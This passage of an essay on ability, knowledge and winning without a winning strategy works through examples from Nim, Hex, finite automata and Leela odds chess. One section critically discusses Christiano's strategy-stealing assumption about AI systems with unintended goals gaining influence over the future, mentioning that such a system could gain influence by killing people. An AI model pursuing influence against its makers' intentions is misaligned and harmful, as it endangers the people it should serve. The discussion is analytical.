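The language in *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (Knight and Maubert, 2019) can express that a strategy is uniform, that the agent knows it works, or that the agent knows only that some strategy works, instead of building any of these requirements into the meaning of "there is a strategy". This seems wise, since part of the disagreement was about which of these things people meant by "can".

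The correction makes ability harder to compute. Jamroga and Ågotnes report that the time to check an ATL formula in a finite model grows in proportion to the number of transitions and the length of the formula. For logics with uniform strategies, including their own, the problem belongs to a class for which computer scientists don't expect a comparably fast method. We can no longer choose the best action one state at a time, because a choice in one state fixes the choice in every state that looks the same to the agent.

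### Groups whose members each know a part

Suppose two robbers face the vault with ten codes. One knows that the code is 6 or 7, and the other knows that it is 7 or 8. Neither knows which digit to dial, but if they talk, they can work out that it is 7. Logicians use the term *distributed knowledge* for what a group would know if its members pooled their information.

The two robbers have the power to open the vault only if they can talk first. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) uses a common definition, under which a group's strategy must work from every state that at least one member considers possible. For the robbers, these are the states with codes 6, 7 and 8, and no digit works in all three, so they can't open the vault. This standard is right for robbers who have to act without communicating. If they can meet beforehand, their strategy only has to work from the states that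 both of them consider possible. The code must then be 7, and they can open the vault.

Pooling can also give a group a power that none of its members had. When two groups join, each can normally contribute what it could already force. Here neither robber could force the vault open alone, but after a short conversation the pair can guarantee a win.

The person who identifies a strategy need not be the one who carries it out. In another of Jamroga and Ågotnes's examples, a company has to choose how to start production, and the right choice depends on market conditions that its managers can't recognize. One expert can recognize an oligopoly and another can recognize a bad economy. When neither condition holds and the market favors small firms, the two experts can tell the company what to do only by working together, since each can rule out only the condition they can recognize.

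Agents who cannot communicate may fail even when they all know that a particular plan would win. Jamroga and Ågotnes describe two robots that each hold one card from a deck of an ace, a king and a queen, and see only their own. The ace beats both other cards and the king beats the queen. Robot a may swap its card for the one left in the deck. At the same time, robot b may change the rules so that the queen beats the ace. We can treat the robots as a team that wins if a ends up with the better card.

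Suppose a holds the ace and b holds the queen. They win if a keeps its card and b leaves the rules alone. Both know this, because a has the best card and b has the worst. But a doesn't know that b knows it. As far as a can tell, b might hold the king. In that case b would think that a might hold the queen, and with those cards the plan would lose. The plan would be *common knowledge* if both knew that it worked, both knew that both knew, and so on without end. A team that has to settle on a plan without talking may need common knowledge, since each member has to be confident that the other will follow the same plan.

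Members of a team may also not know each other's strategies. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, study this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with hidden information. A player who knows her partner's strategy can learn from his moves. In the situation they examine, he can safely make the move that informs her only if he knows that she knows his strategy. The robbers might be in a similar position if they had agreed that a knock means "it isn't 6". The first robber could then infer from a knock that the code is 7. But if the second robber isn't sure that his partner remembers the signal, he may decide that knocking will only bring a guard. Sierra Miranda and Studer also show that agents need common knowledge of their strategies to solve the consensus problem, in which they must agree on one of two values.

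### Does an agent have power if it doesn't know which act would work?

The robber can open the safe at lunchtime in the sense that he is able to type any five digits, including the correct code, 23087. In another sense he can't, because he doesn't know which digits to type. Philosophers who write about power have to decide which sense they mean.

Goldman's test, in which we imagine a person with opposite wishes, applies to the robber without any added condition about knowledge. If he wanted the safe open, he would type some number, almost certainly a wrong one, and the safe would stay shut. So he lacks the power to open it, because his ignorance affects what he would do.

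But suppose the code, 23087, is also the last five digits of his sister's phone number, and that he would type them. The safe would open if he wanted it open, and he could leave it alone if he wanted it shut. The test then seems to give him complete power over the safe, even though he would open it only by luck. De re knowledge avoids this result because it requires a strategy that works for every code he can't rule out, and typing his sister's number works for only one.

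The political theorist Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), distinguishes *ability* from *ableness*. Roughly, a person keeps an ability when her circumstances change, but she has ableness only if her present circumstances let her use it. A safecracker who can work out codes by listening to the lock keeps this ability from bank to bank. A thief who has found a note of today's code can open one safe until the banker changes the code. Both are able to open that safe now, but the safecracker has an ability that the thief lacks.

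The distinction doesn't settle whether the robber is able to open the safe at lunchtime. He has the ability to type and the keypad is in front of him, so he is able to open it if opportunity depends only on physical circumstances, but not if a missing piece of information counts as a missing opportunity.

Which sense we need depends on why we are asking. A bank manager deciding what to keep secret should use the physical sense, because the danger is that a robber could open the safe if somebody told him the code. If a customer is trapped in the vault, we shouldn't blame a clerk for failing to open it when she had no way of knowing the code. In a contest, we have to count ignorance too, because a person who doesn't know the code will probably not get his way.

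However, de re knowledge is too strict a test for comparing opponents. A robber who has narrowed the code down to two numbers doesn't know de re how to open the safe, and neither does one who has no idea what the code is. But if each picks at random among the numbers he can't rule out, the first succeeds half the time and the second once in 100,000 attempts. We can measure this difference by how much a piece of information raises an agent's guarantee.

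### What information is worth

Suppose Ann learns only whether Ben's code is in the lower half, 0 to 4, or the upper half, 5 to 9. If she wants the vault open, she picks one of the five digits in the half that contains the code at random and succeeds with probability 0.2, whatever the code is. She can't guarantee more, because Ben can hold her to 0.2 by choosing his code with a fair ten-sided die. If she wants the vault shut, she dials a digit from the other half and is certain to succeed. Learning the half therefore raises the probability she can guarantee from 0.1 to 0.2 for opening the vault and from 0.9 to 1 for keeping it shut.

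Ben's guarantees fall by as much as Ann's rise. His guarantee of keeping the vault shut falls from 0.9 to 0.8, and his guarantee of opening it, if he wanted it open, falls from 0.1 to 0. Adding each agent's guarantees under the original and exchanged preferences now gives Ann 1.2 and Ben 0.8. Better clues raise Ann's total further.

| What Ann learns before dialing | Her guarantee of opening | Her guarantee of closing | Her total |
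|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Whether the code is 7 | about 0.11 | 1 | about 1.11 |
| Which half the code is in | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Which of five pairs the code is in (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| The code | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Learning whether the code is 7 helps Ann less than learning which half it is in, although both are answers to a yes-or-no question. If the factory had set the code at random, the two answers would be equally useful for opening the vault. Ann would learn that the code is 7 one time in ten and always succeed, and the other nine times she would have one chance in nine, which gives

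1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 1/9 = 0.2.

But Ben can avoid setting 7 and choose at random among the other nine digits, so that Ann succeeds only one time in nine. He can't avoid both halves, so the question about halves remains just as useful to Ann. Information about an opponent's choice may therefore be worth less than the same information about a chance event.

It can never be worth less than nothing to an agent whose opponent has fully opposed preferences, as long as it costs nothing and gives the opponent no new options. An agent who receives a clue can still play any strategy that was available without it, by ignoring the clue. Let U be the set of mixed strategies Ann has without the clue and I the set she has with it, so that I contains everything in U. If P(p, q) is again the probability that she wins, then

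max over p in I of min over q of P(p, q) ≥ max over p in U of min over q of P(p, q),

because the best choice from a larger set is at least as good as the best choice from a smaller one. Even a clue that may be false can't lower her guarantee. It can lower her actual chances if she trusts it. Should somebody tell her wrongly that the code is in the lower half, she will dial one of those digits and the vault will stay shut.

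This argument doesn't depend on what the opponent wants, so an agent's guarantee can't fall in other kinds of game either. But when preferences are only partly opposed, agents can often get more than their guarantees, and information can make them lose this extra amount.

Suppose Vera has inherited a crate of old wine, which is equally likely to be good or spoiled. The crate is worth $800 to her and $1,000 to Wes if the wine is good, and nothing to either if it is spoiled. If neither knows which, the crate is worth $400 to her and $500 to him on average. They can agree on a price of $450, and each expects to gain $50.

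Now suppose Vera has the wine tested, and Wes knows this but can't see the result. At any price below $800, she will sell only if the wine is spoiled, so he won't buy. At $800 or more, she may sell either way, but he won't pay that much for a crate that is worth $500 to him on average. So Vera keeps the crate, which is worth $400 to her on average. She would have been $50 better off if she had never had it tested, or if she could prove to Wes what the test found. She could always guarantee herself the $400 by keeping the wine, but the other $50 depended on Wes's willingness to buy, and he was willing only as long as she knew no more than he did.

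## Beating an opponent who has not worked out the best strategy

The robber could have opened the safe if somebody had told him the code, whereas a chess novice has all the facts he needs but loses because he hasn't worked out the best moves. Nobody knows how to play chess perfectly, so we can't measure exactly how far the novice falls short of perfect play, but we can in a simpler game.

### Nim with heaps of three, four and five

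In Nim, two players take turns choosing a heap of stones and removing one or more stones from it. Whoever takes the last stone wins. Suppose the heaps contain 3, 4 and 5 stones. Nim has no hidden information, chance or draws, so by Zermelo's theorem one of the players can force a win.

To find out which, we write each heap as a sum of ones, twos and fours, using each at most once.

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
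|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The *nim-sum* is the sum of the numbers whose columns have an odd total. Here only the twos have an odd total, so the nim-sum is 2. If every total is even, the nim-sum is 0, and we call the position balanced.

Every move from a balanced position unbalances it, because the move changes a single row, which changes at least one column total by one. From an unbalanced position, a player can always restore the balance. She finds the leftmost column with an odd total, picks a heap that has a 1 in that column, and switches that heap's digit in every column with an odd total. This subtracts the leftmost column's place value from the heap and adds at most the place values of the columns to its right, which sum to less, so the heap shrinks and the move is legal. A player who balances the position on every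 turn will take the last stone, because the empty table is balanced and her opponent can never leave a balanced position.

With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, only the heap of 3 has a 1 in the odd column. The first player should take two stones from it, leaving 1, 4 and 5. To balance the position with another heap, he would have to turn the 4 into a 6 or the 5 into a 7, and players can't add stones. He has 12 possible opening moves, one for each stone, and only this one lets him force a win.

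Suppose the first player is a novice who chooses every move uniformly at random, and the second player is an expert who knows the nim-sum. The novice's first move leaves an unbalanced position with probability 11/12, and the expert then wins for certain, so the novice loses with probability at least 11/12.

His chances are in fact much worse, because after a correct start he has to keep finding the right move. The expert can't balance 1, 4 and 5, but she can make his task hard by removing the single stone. He then has nine moves, of which only one is right, taking one stone from the 5. If she continues to take one stone at a time, he next needs the one right move out of seven, then out of five, then out of three. The probability that he wins is

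1/12 × 1/9 × 1/7 × 1/5 × 1/3 = 1/11,340.

### Forcing belongs to the seat

Before the first move, only the novice could force a win, so under the strong definition only he had the power to win. If they swap places, the expert can force a win, but so could anyone else who moved first. The definition ranks the roles in the game, so it gives an expert and a novice in the same role exactly the same power.

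If each player instead wanted the other to take the last stone, the first player could still force the result he wanted. He would play as before until only one heap had more than one stone, then reduce that heap to leave an odd number of one-stone heaps. So his guarantees for the two outcomes add up to 2 and hers add up to 0, although she beats him in all but one of 11,340 games.

The novice passes the test for knowing de re how to win. The robber at lunchtime failed it, because he had a winning strategy but didn't know which one it was. The novice sees all the stones, so he can't confuse the actual situation with any other, and one strategy wins in it. But the test assumes what philosophers call *logical omniscience*, which means knowing everything that follows from what one knows. It follows from the rules and the sizes of the heaps that the novice should take two stones from the heap of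 3, but he hasn't drawn that conclusion.

We could count only the strategies a player can find. This describes the novice better, but then we have to say how much time and help he gets. Only 120 positions can arise from these heaps, so he could work backwards through all of them in an afternoon with pencil and paper. If somebody explained the nim-sum to him, he could play perfectly within minutes. With ten seconds for each move and no explanation, he would probably lose.

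We can also compare the players by having each play both seats. The expert is certain to win when she moves first and almost certain to win when she moves second, whereas two experts would win one game each. The difference measures her advantage in skill, with the advantage of the seat removed. Unlike the strong definition, though, this measure requires an assumption about how the novice plays, so it holds only for this novice.

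### Winning strategies that nobody can find

An expert at Nim needs to know only one short rule. The computer scientist Aviezri Fraenkel points out that Nim can have more possible moves than chess even with moderate-sized heaps, so the number of moves alone can't explain why chess is hard. He raises the possibility that chess also has an easy strategy that everyone has missed.

In some games, we can prove that a player has a winning strategy without finding out what it is. Hex is played on a symmetric board of hexagonal cells, which Red and Blue take turns coloring. Red wins by connecting the top to the bottom, and Blue by connecting the left side to the right. A full board always contains exactly one of these connections, so there are no draws. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) sets out John Nash's proof that the first player can force a win. Suppose the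 second player had a winning strategy. The first player could then color any cell, pretend it was still empty, and follow that strategy. If the strategy required the cell he already had, he could color any other empty cell instead. An extra cell never hurts its owner in Hex, so he would win. Both players can't win, so the second player has no winning strategy. Since there are no draws, the first player must have one.

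The proof doesn't show the first player how to begin. We can construct an even plainer case from a remark by Bodwin and Grossman. If one side can force a win in a game, a player who is allowed to choose sides before it starts has a winning strategy, which begins with picking the right side. Chess is such a game if a draw counts as a win for Black, but nobody knows which side can force the win. A novice who can choose sides against a master therefore has a winning strategy, but will lose nearly every game.

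Bodwin and Grossman asked whether a clever method could recover the winning move from proofs like Nash's. They studied a wider class of games, including Hex, in which players claim items and win by completing certain sets. The same proof applies to this class, but finding the first player's winning move is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists don't expect to find a fast method for such problems.

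The proof builds a symmetric game from a difficult Hex position. It uses Reisch's earlier result that deciding who can win from a partly filled Hex board is also PSPACE-hard. The new game has two copies of such a board and two tokens, one red and one blue. A player who takes both tokens wins, so when one player takes a token, the other has to take the remaining one. The owner of the red token then needs a red connection on either board, and the owner of the blue token needs a blue connection on both. If Blue can win the original position, the only winning first move is to take the blue token, but if Red can win it, that move loses. Anyone who could always find a winning first move could therefore also work out who can win the Hex position.

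This doesn't prove that Hex is hard from an empty board. As Bodwin and Grossman say, a talented player might be able to win while avoiding the difficult positions.

If a game has finitely many positions, a computer with enough time can find the best strategy by working backwards. This isn't true of all games with infinitely many positions, even if they last only a few moves. *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) gives a one-move example in which a player names a number and wins if a certain computer program stops within that many steps. The player can win if the program ever stops, but no general method can determine whether a program will.

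In 1957, Michael Rabin described a three-move game in which we know who can win, but no computer program could play the winning strategy. Suppes (1958), in *Review of Rabin, Effective computability of winning strategies*, called the result "intuitively surprising". In the game, a program prints an endless list of numbers. The first player names a number i, the second names a number j, and the first then names a position k on the list. The first player wins if the number at position k is i + j, so the second player wants i + j to be a number that the program never prints.

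Infinitely many numbers never appear on the list, so for any i the second player can win by choosing j so that i + j is a missing number. But Rabin used a list for which no program can produce infinitely many numbers that are all missing from it. Emil Post had shown that such lists exist. If a program could compute a winning j for every i, we could run it for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and add each i to the answer to produce infinitely many missing numbers, which is impossible. The second player therefore has a winning strategy that no computer can follow, although anyone can check who has won by running the printing program as far as position k.

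Some winning strategies are even harder to find. Blass (1972), in *Complexity of Winning Strategies*, shows that when a game goes on forever under computable rules, a winning strategy may have to come from an arbitrarily high level of the hyperarithmetical hierarchy, which logicians use to rank uncomputable functions.

Chess has finitely many positions, so a perfect strategy could be computed given enough time. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein studied chess on an n by n board, without the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves with no capture or pawn move, and proved the result stated in their paper's title, *Computing a perfect strategy for nxn chess requires time exponential in n*. If the time doubled with each extra row and column, for instance, a 64 by 64 board would take about 70 million billion times as long as an ordinary 8 by 8 one.

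The theorem is about how the time grows with the size of the board, so it doesn't rule out a shortcut for the usual 8 by 8 board. In principle, a beginner could play perfectly by looking up each move in a table that lists the best move for every position. But nobody has come close to making such a table, so masters and novices both play without one, and the master wins because she makes fewer or smaller mistakes.

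### Playing for an opponent's mistakes

An agent can also benefit from knowing a particular opponent's mistakes. Suppose Ben sets the code of the vault without using a die. He likes the digit 1, so he sets it with probability 0.3 and each of the other nine digits with probability about 0.078. If Ann uses a die, she still opens the vault with probability 0.1, which is what she can guarantee herself. Ben's habit doesn't hurt him as long as she doesn't know about it. If she does, she can dial 1 and get in with probability 0.3. But if Ben foresees this, he will set another digit and she won't get in.

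This is *exploiting*, which means playing for an opponent's expected mistakes at the risk of getting less than one's guarantee. To see where the profit comes from, let v be Ann's guarantee, p* a strategy that secures it, and q the strategy that Ben actually uses. If P(p, q) is the probability that the vault opens, the most Ann can get against this Ben is

max over p of P(p, q) = v + [P(p*, q) − v] + [max over p of P(p, q) − P(p*, q)].

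The first bracket is what she gains from his errors if she plays as she would against anybody, and the second is the extra she gains by knowing about those errors. Here the formula gives 0.3 = 0.1 + 0 + 0.2, so the whole gain of 0.2 from his errors comes from this knowledge.

Suppose that Ben also forgets to lock the vault one night in five, so that it opens whatever Ann dials. If she chooses her digit with a die, she gets in with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. If she dials 1, this rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. Her guarantee is still 0.1, so she gains 0.18 from his forgetting to lock the vault, even if she knows nothing about his habits, and another 0.16 from knowing that he likes the digit 1.

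In Nim, the novice's errors alone are nearly enough for the expert to win. When she moves second, her guaranteed chance of winning is 0. Suppose she balances the position whenever she can but makes the worst possible move whenever she can't. After a correct start by the novice, she would take the whole heap of 5, leaving 1 and 4. Only one of his five possible moves would then be right, so his chance of winning, including the 1/12 chance of a correct start, would be 1/12 × 1/5 = 1/60. If she took one stone at a time instead, his chance would fall to 1/11,340. She makes that choice because she expects mistakes, but it carries no risk, since a perfect opponent would beat her whatever she did.

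Ann does take a risk. If f is the probability that Ben has foreseen her plan, dialing 1 gives her 0.3 × (1 − f), which is more than 0.1 only if f is below 2/3. She can hedge by dialing 1 a quarter of the time and rolling the die otherwise, which gives her 0.15 if she is right about Ben and at least 0.075 if she is wrong.

Ann cannot easily judge f, because Ben may have shown her the habit on purpose. Suppose they play every night, and he sets 1 with probability 0.3 until she starts dialing it every time. From then on, he loses 0.2 compared with rolling a die each night he keeps up the habit, and gains 0.1 each night he avoids 1 while she still dials it. He comes out ahead if he gets more than two nights of the second kind for each night of the first. Ann can protect herself from this and any other trick by rolling the die, but then she gives up what she could gain from a real habit.

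Suppes reports that Rabin also considered repeated play of the game with the endless list. If the second player always uses the same computable strategy, the first player can learn how to beat it after finitely many games, even though a winning strategy exists for the second player.

### How much larger a machine has to be

Learning an opponent's habits takes memory. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) examines how much more complex one player's strategy must be than the other's for the extra complexity to help. The players repeat a zero-sum game forever, and each uses a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state prescribes an action, and the next state depends on the current one and the opponent's latest action. For a vault with the codes 0 and 1, Ben might use a two-state machine that sets the code to 0 until Ann dials 0, and to 1 from then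 on. Each player picks a machine before the first round, possibly at random, and the payoff is the long-run average over rounds.

Let V(G) be the value of a single round of the game G, meaning the payoff that the first player can guarantee and to which the second player can limit him. Let V(Gₙ,ₘ) be the value of the repeated game when the first player's machine has n states and the second player's has m. Ben-Porath's main theorem is about a second player who has Q(n) states, where Q(n) is at least n. If

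ln Q(n) / n → 0 as n → ∞,

then V(Gₙ,Q₍ₙ₎) → V(G).

The condition holds whenever Q(n) is a polynomial, such as n² or even n¹⁰⁰. So if Ben has n states and Ann has n², then as n grows, the share of rounds in which she can be sure of opening the two-code vault approaches one half, the same share she could get by tossing a coin in every round.

Ben can protect himself by choosing n codes with coin flips and having his machine repeat them in a cycle. At the start of each cycle, Ann's machine is in one of its Q(n) states, which determines how it guesses the coming codes. The probability that a given way of guessing is right much more than half the time against a random sequence shrinks exponentially with n. The probability that at least one of her Q(n) ways does this well is at most Q(n) times as large, so it also shrinks to zero unless Q(n) grows exponentially.

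With a large enough machine, however, Ann can open the vault in almost every round. Ben-Porath also proves that a sufficiently large automaton holds the opponent to what he could guarantee without randomizing, which for Ben is nothing. Ann's machine contains a plan for each machine Ben could have picked. It starts with the plan for one of them and switches to another plan when Ben does something that machine wouldn't have done. Eventually it predicts every code. Ben's coin toss doesn't protect him, because he tosses only before the first round and Ann has unlimited time to discover the result.

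Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, works out how many states Ann's machine needs in a game that is in effect the vault with two codes. Ben-Porath's method uses n²ⁿ⁺² × 2ⁿ states, or about 10²⁵ if Ben's machine has ten. Makarov shows that 2ⁿ times some polynomial in n is enough to win all but finitely many rounds against every machine with n states, and that for large n about 2ⁿ are necessary. He saves states by not identifying Ben's whole machine, because how it would have reacted to Ann losing doesn't matter as long as she keeps winning.

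A moderate advantage in ability can still be worth a lot. Ben-Porath distinguishes the complexity of a strategy from the difficulty of selecting it, and deals only with complexity. His players can consider every machine of the permitted size, which a novice can't do. Ben's defense is also easy to find, since anybody can toss a coin. But a novice who randomizes his moves at Nim loses almost every game, and he would do no better at chess against a master.

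### Copying a stronger opponent

If the stronger agent wins by using a better strategy, the weaker one may be able to copy it, sometimes without understanding it. A novice could play two chess masters at once, as White against one and Black against the other, and repeat each master's moves against the other. The masters would in effect be playing each other, so the novice would either win one game and lose one or draw both. In Nim with two equal heaps, the second player can always win by taking as many stones from one heap as the first player has just taken from the other.

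The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a much more general version, called the *strategy-stealing assumption* after the type of argument Nash used for Hex. It concerns AI systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to gain influence over the future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain about as much.

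The essay *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates this idea with hedge funds. A fund with a million dollars gives $100,000 to a competitor by mistake. If the competitor can triple its money every year while the fund can only double its money, the competitor will be richer after six years. But the fund can split its remaining $900,000 equally into nine funds that each invest exactly as the competitor does. By symmetry, each should do as well as the competitor, so together they should keep 90 percent of the total.

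The fund first has to find out what the competitor is doing, but investment firms keep their methods secret. Even watching every move may not be enough. A novice who has seen the expert open with heaps of 3, 4 and 5 might remember to take two stones from the 3. But that move loses with heaps of 3, 4 and 6, where he should take only one stone from the 3. He needs to know the rule behind her moves to copy her in a position he hasn't seen.

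An agent may also understand a strategy but be unable to carry it out. The essay's example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go by searching through a vast number of possible continuations, which a human player can't do even after learning that this is how it plays. A more detailed description of the strategy can make up for less skill. A fund without good engineers can't do much with the knowledge that its competitor trains a large model on market data, but it might succeed with the competitor's code and data.

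Copying can also come too late. After the first player takes two stones from the heap of 3, only one is left, so the second player can't copy the move.

Defenders of the assumption can reply that a player doesn't have to watch the opponent. In Nash's proof, the first player doesn't see the second player's strategy and only needs to be able to use it if it exists. Similarly, people might have AI systems working for them that are just as good at finding strategies. This would deal with secrecy, and perhaps with the difficulty of carrying out the strategy, but only by making the two sides equally skilled. A novice who takes every move from a strong chess program may well match a master, but this doesn't show that a weaker player can keep up with a stronger one.

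Even when agents are equally skilled, some strategies are useful only for certain goals. For example, a system that doesn't need people could gain influence by killing them, but people who want to survive can't gain anything by copying that strategy.

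## Evidence from chess engines that start with fewer pieces

A Nim expert who moves second beats a novice nearly every time, although only the novice can force a win. Chess players can create a similar contest by playing at *odds*, where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, such as the queen in a game at queen odds.

Experts and engines judge that the side with an extra queen or knight should win, though nobody has proved this, since chess with a piece missing is also unsolved. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the start of one contest, in which the engine lacks its queen and the human only a knight, as "a resignable position". If this judgement is right, the human can force a win, and every half point the engine scores depends on a human mistake. Odds chess is also a harder test than our game of Nim, because some of the best players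 in the world fail to find the winning strategy.

### Programming an engine to expect mistakes

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess engine built on a neural network that learns by playing against itself. Since about the end of 2023, volunteers have developed versions for odds chess, and people can play against these versions on the website Lichess.

At first the developers only changed a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, explains that this helps because an engine that is a piece down needs to keep the position tense more than it needs to find the objectively best move. It often has to make its position even worse, for example by giving up more pawns, to get any chance of winning.

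The developers then trained networks specifically for odds games. Kaufman reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games, in which a Leela network played without a piece against another network that had learned to imitate human players. The two never swapped colors, so the new network learned odds play for one side and human play for the other. This lets the engine look for moves whose refutation a human is likely to miss.

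The third change was to the search. An engine like Leela explores a tree of possible moves, adding one position at a time. When it is the opponent's turn in the tree, an ordinary search gives a growing share of its visits to the replies that turn out best for the opponent. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) instead fixes each reply's share after a set number of visits. The engine keeps searching deeper for its own moves, but the opponent's bad replies keep the share they had at that point.

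Suppose Leela can play a quiet move that gives it a 10 percent chance of winning, or set a trap that gives it a 60 percent chance if the human misses the one good reply and 5 percent if they find it. A search that assumes the human will find the good reply values the trap at 5 percent and rejects it. If the frozen proportions give that reply only 30 percent of the visits, the search values the trap at 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 60 = 43.5 percent, and Leela sets it.

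Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, Leela played worse as the search grew beyond 800 positions. A deep enough search finds the refutation of every trap, so the engine stops setting them. At 20,000 positions, the two searches were tested from the same starting position against the same opponent, and differed only in what they assumed about the opponent's replies. Changing that assumption raised Leela's result by about 56 percentage points, from 25.4 percent to 81.7 percent.

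According to Joshi, the new search also raised the Leela programs' Elo ratings against humans by about 150 points. A player rated 150 points above her opponent should score about 70 percent of the possible points.

The engine risks little by playing for mistakes while its position is lost anyway. But once the human has made enough errors to level the game, a failed trap could lose a game that the engine might have drawn. The developers have recently made the engine search more positions when its position is no longer objectively lost.

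### The results

Chess players write a time limit as two numbers, so 3+2 means each player starts with three minutes and gains two seconds with every move. Very fast games are called bullet, games of about three to five minutes are called blitz, and games of an hour or more are called classical.

| Handicap | Leela's opponents | Time limit | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara, March 2024 | 5+3, later 3+2 and 3+1 | 2 wins, 2 draws, 6 losses |
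| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15+10 | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Three players from the world's top 50, 2024 | 3+2 | 27 wins, 11 draws, 0 losses |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | 3+2 | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | Grandmasters from the world's top 50, 2025 | Mostly 3+2 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | 90+30 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
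| Queen | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Bullet | Match drawn |
| Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | 3+1 | Lost 14–20 |

Navara's win shows that a good player can beat the early version, which had contempt but no special network. He played through more than 250 of Leela's games beforehand and set himself rules, such as exchanging queens when possible and keeping the position simple. Sadler, who commented on the match, reports that Navara lost two games, both after he had shortened the time limit to give Leela better chances.

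A few months later, the first specially trained network beat Lenderman, another grandmaster, in an unofficial match. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, notes that the engine Komodo Dragon had the best previous result at knight odds with this much time, winning 3 games, drawing 8 and losing 10 against grandmasters.

The results against the three top-50 players come from a forum thread, *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* (2024). A contributor to the thread added four more games by an account that he thought was "almost surely" that of Anish Giri, one of the three players. The account won one of those games, so Leela's unbeaten record probably didn't last.

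Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, played three matches against Leela. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) writes that Nakamura was surprised to lose at rook odds, and by so much. He had White in eight of the fourteen games, so in those he had the first move as well as the extra rook. Nakamura said his many losses rattled him, but Kaufman points out that both of his wins came near the end.

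The fullest account is Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, from December 2025. It lists the games that identified grandmasters from the top 50 had played against Leela at rook odds since February of that year, probably including Nakamura's. Leela scored 44.5 points out of 59 against these opponents, whose average rating was 2714. Its performance rating was 2909, which is roughly the rating that would predict that score against them.

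The classical games took place at a club in Jerusalem, where the humans had 90 minutes each and Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, in up to twelve games at once. These opponents were much weaker, with an average rating of 2166, and Leela's performance rating was 2321. The games roughly fit the pattern of a player who wins by waiting for mistakes. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97 percent, as measured by the engine Stockfish, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent. In most of its wins, Leela kept the position complicated until the human overlooked something deep or ran short of time, rather than benefiting from an obvious blunder.

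### More time and bigger handicaps

The two performance ratings at rook odds differ by about 600 points. If we take them at face value, a grandmaster rated 2600 who starts with an extra rook should score about 14 percent against Leela in blitz and 83 percent in classical chess. The rules and the starting position are the same in both cases, so whether the grandmaster or the engine is the favorite depends on how long the grandmaster has to think. (The gap is usually about 500 points even without odds, so most of it isn't special to these games.)

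Adding one second per move can help strong players beat Leela at large odds. According to the 2024 forum thread, nobody seemed able to compete with Leela at queen odds with one minute per player, but the very best players could come out ahead if they also gained a second with each move. The extra second also helped in the challenge of March 2026, in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent without the queenside knight. The Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first titled player to score more than half the points over 30 consecutive games. After about 300 games, most with three minutes per player and no added time (3+0), Leela had scored over 86 percent against strong players, so the organizers allowed an extra second per move (3+1). Three grandmasters and nine international masters played at this limit, and only Xiong scored more than half the points and won the prize.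 Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second added more than a minute to the player's original three.

A larger handicap helps the human less than the usual piece values suggest. Those values are 3 points for a knight, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Nakamura scored 12.5 percent at knight odds and 32 percent at rook odds, although he had expected the bigger handicap to make more difference. Based on the results so far, the Leela Chess Zero project values knight, rook and queen odds at about 3, 4 and 8, if removing the pawn in front of the king's bishop counts as 1. It estimates that in classical games, an international master rated about 2400 would have an even match at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would have one at knight odds.

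### How reliable the scores are

Most of these figures come from the developers, who also run the programs on their own computers, tune them and choose the conditions. For a challenge at two-knight odds, for example, they chose 3+0 after a strong player had convincingly beaten the program in test games at 3+1.

The opponents also chose whether to play and when to stop. A player who loses five games may give up, while one who enjoys losing may continue. One account played 221 games at knight odds and won one. People may not try as hard in casual games as they would in a tournament. Most of the games were also fast, which favors the engine.

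The Jerusalem event avoided some of these problems, since it offered prize money for wins and draws and the players sat together in one place. But most of them were young and probably stronger than their ratings, which would make Leela's performance look worse than it was. The format, however, biased the results in Leela's favor, because players who won with an extra rook in the first round played the second at knight odds instead.

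A prize for the first person to succeed is also more likely to go to someone on a lucky run. If Xiong and Leela were evenly matched and there were no draws, he would score at least 20 out of 34 about one time in five. He had a losing record on his first day, so he may have improved with practice or been luckier later.

These problems make the exact ratings doubtful, but they can't easily explain why so many grandmasters lost from positions they would expect to win against each other. Regular losses like these, even if only in fast games, are enough to support the claim that an agent can win without a winning strategy.

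### An amateur with an extra queen

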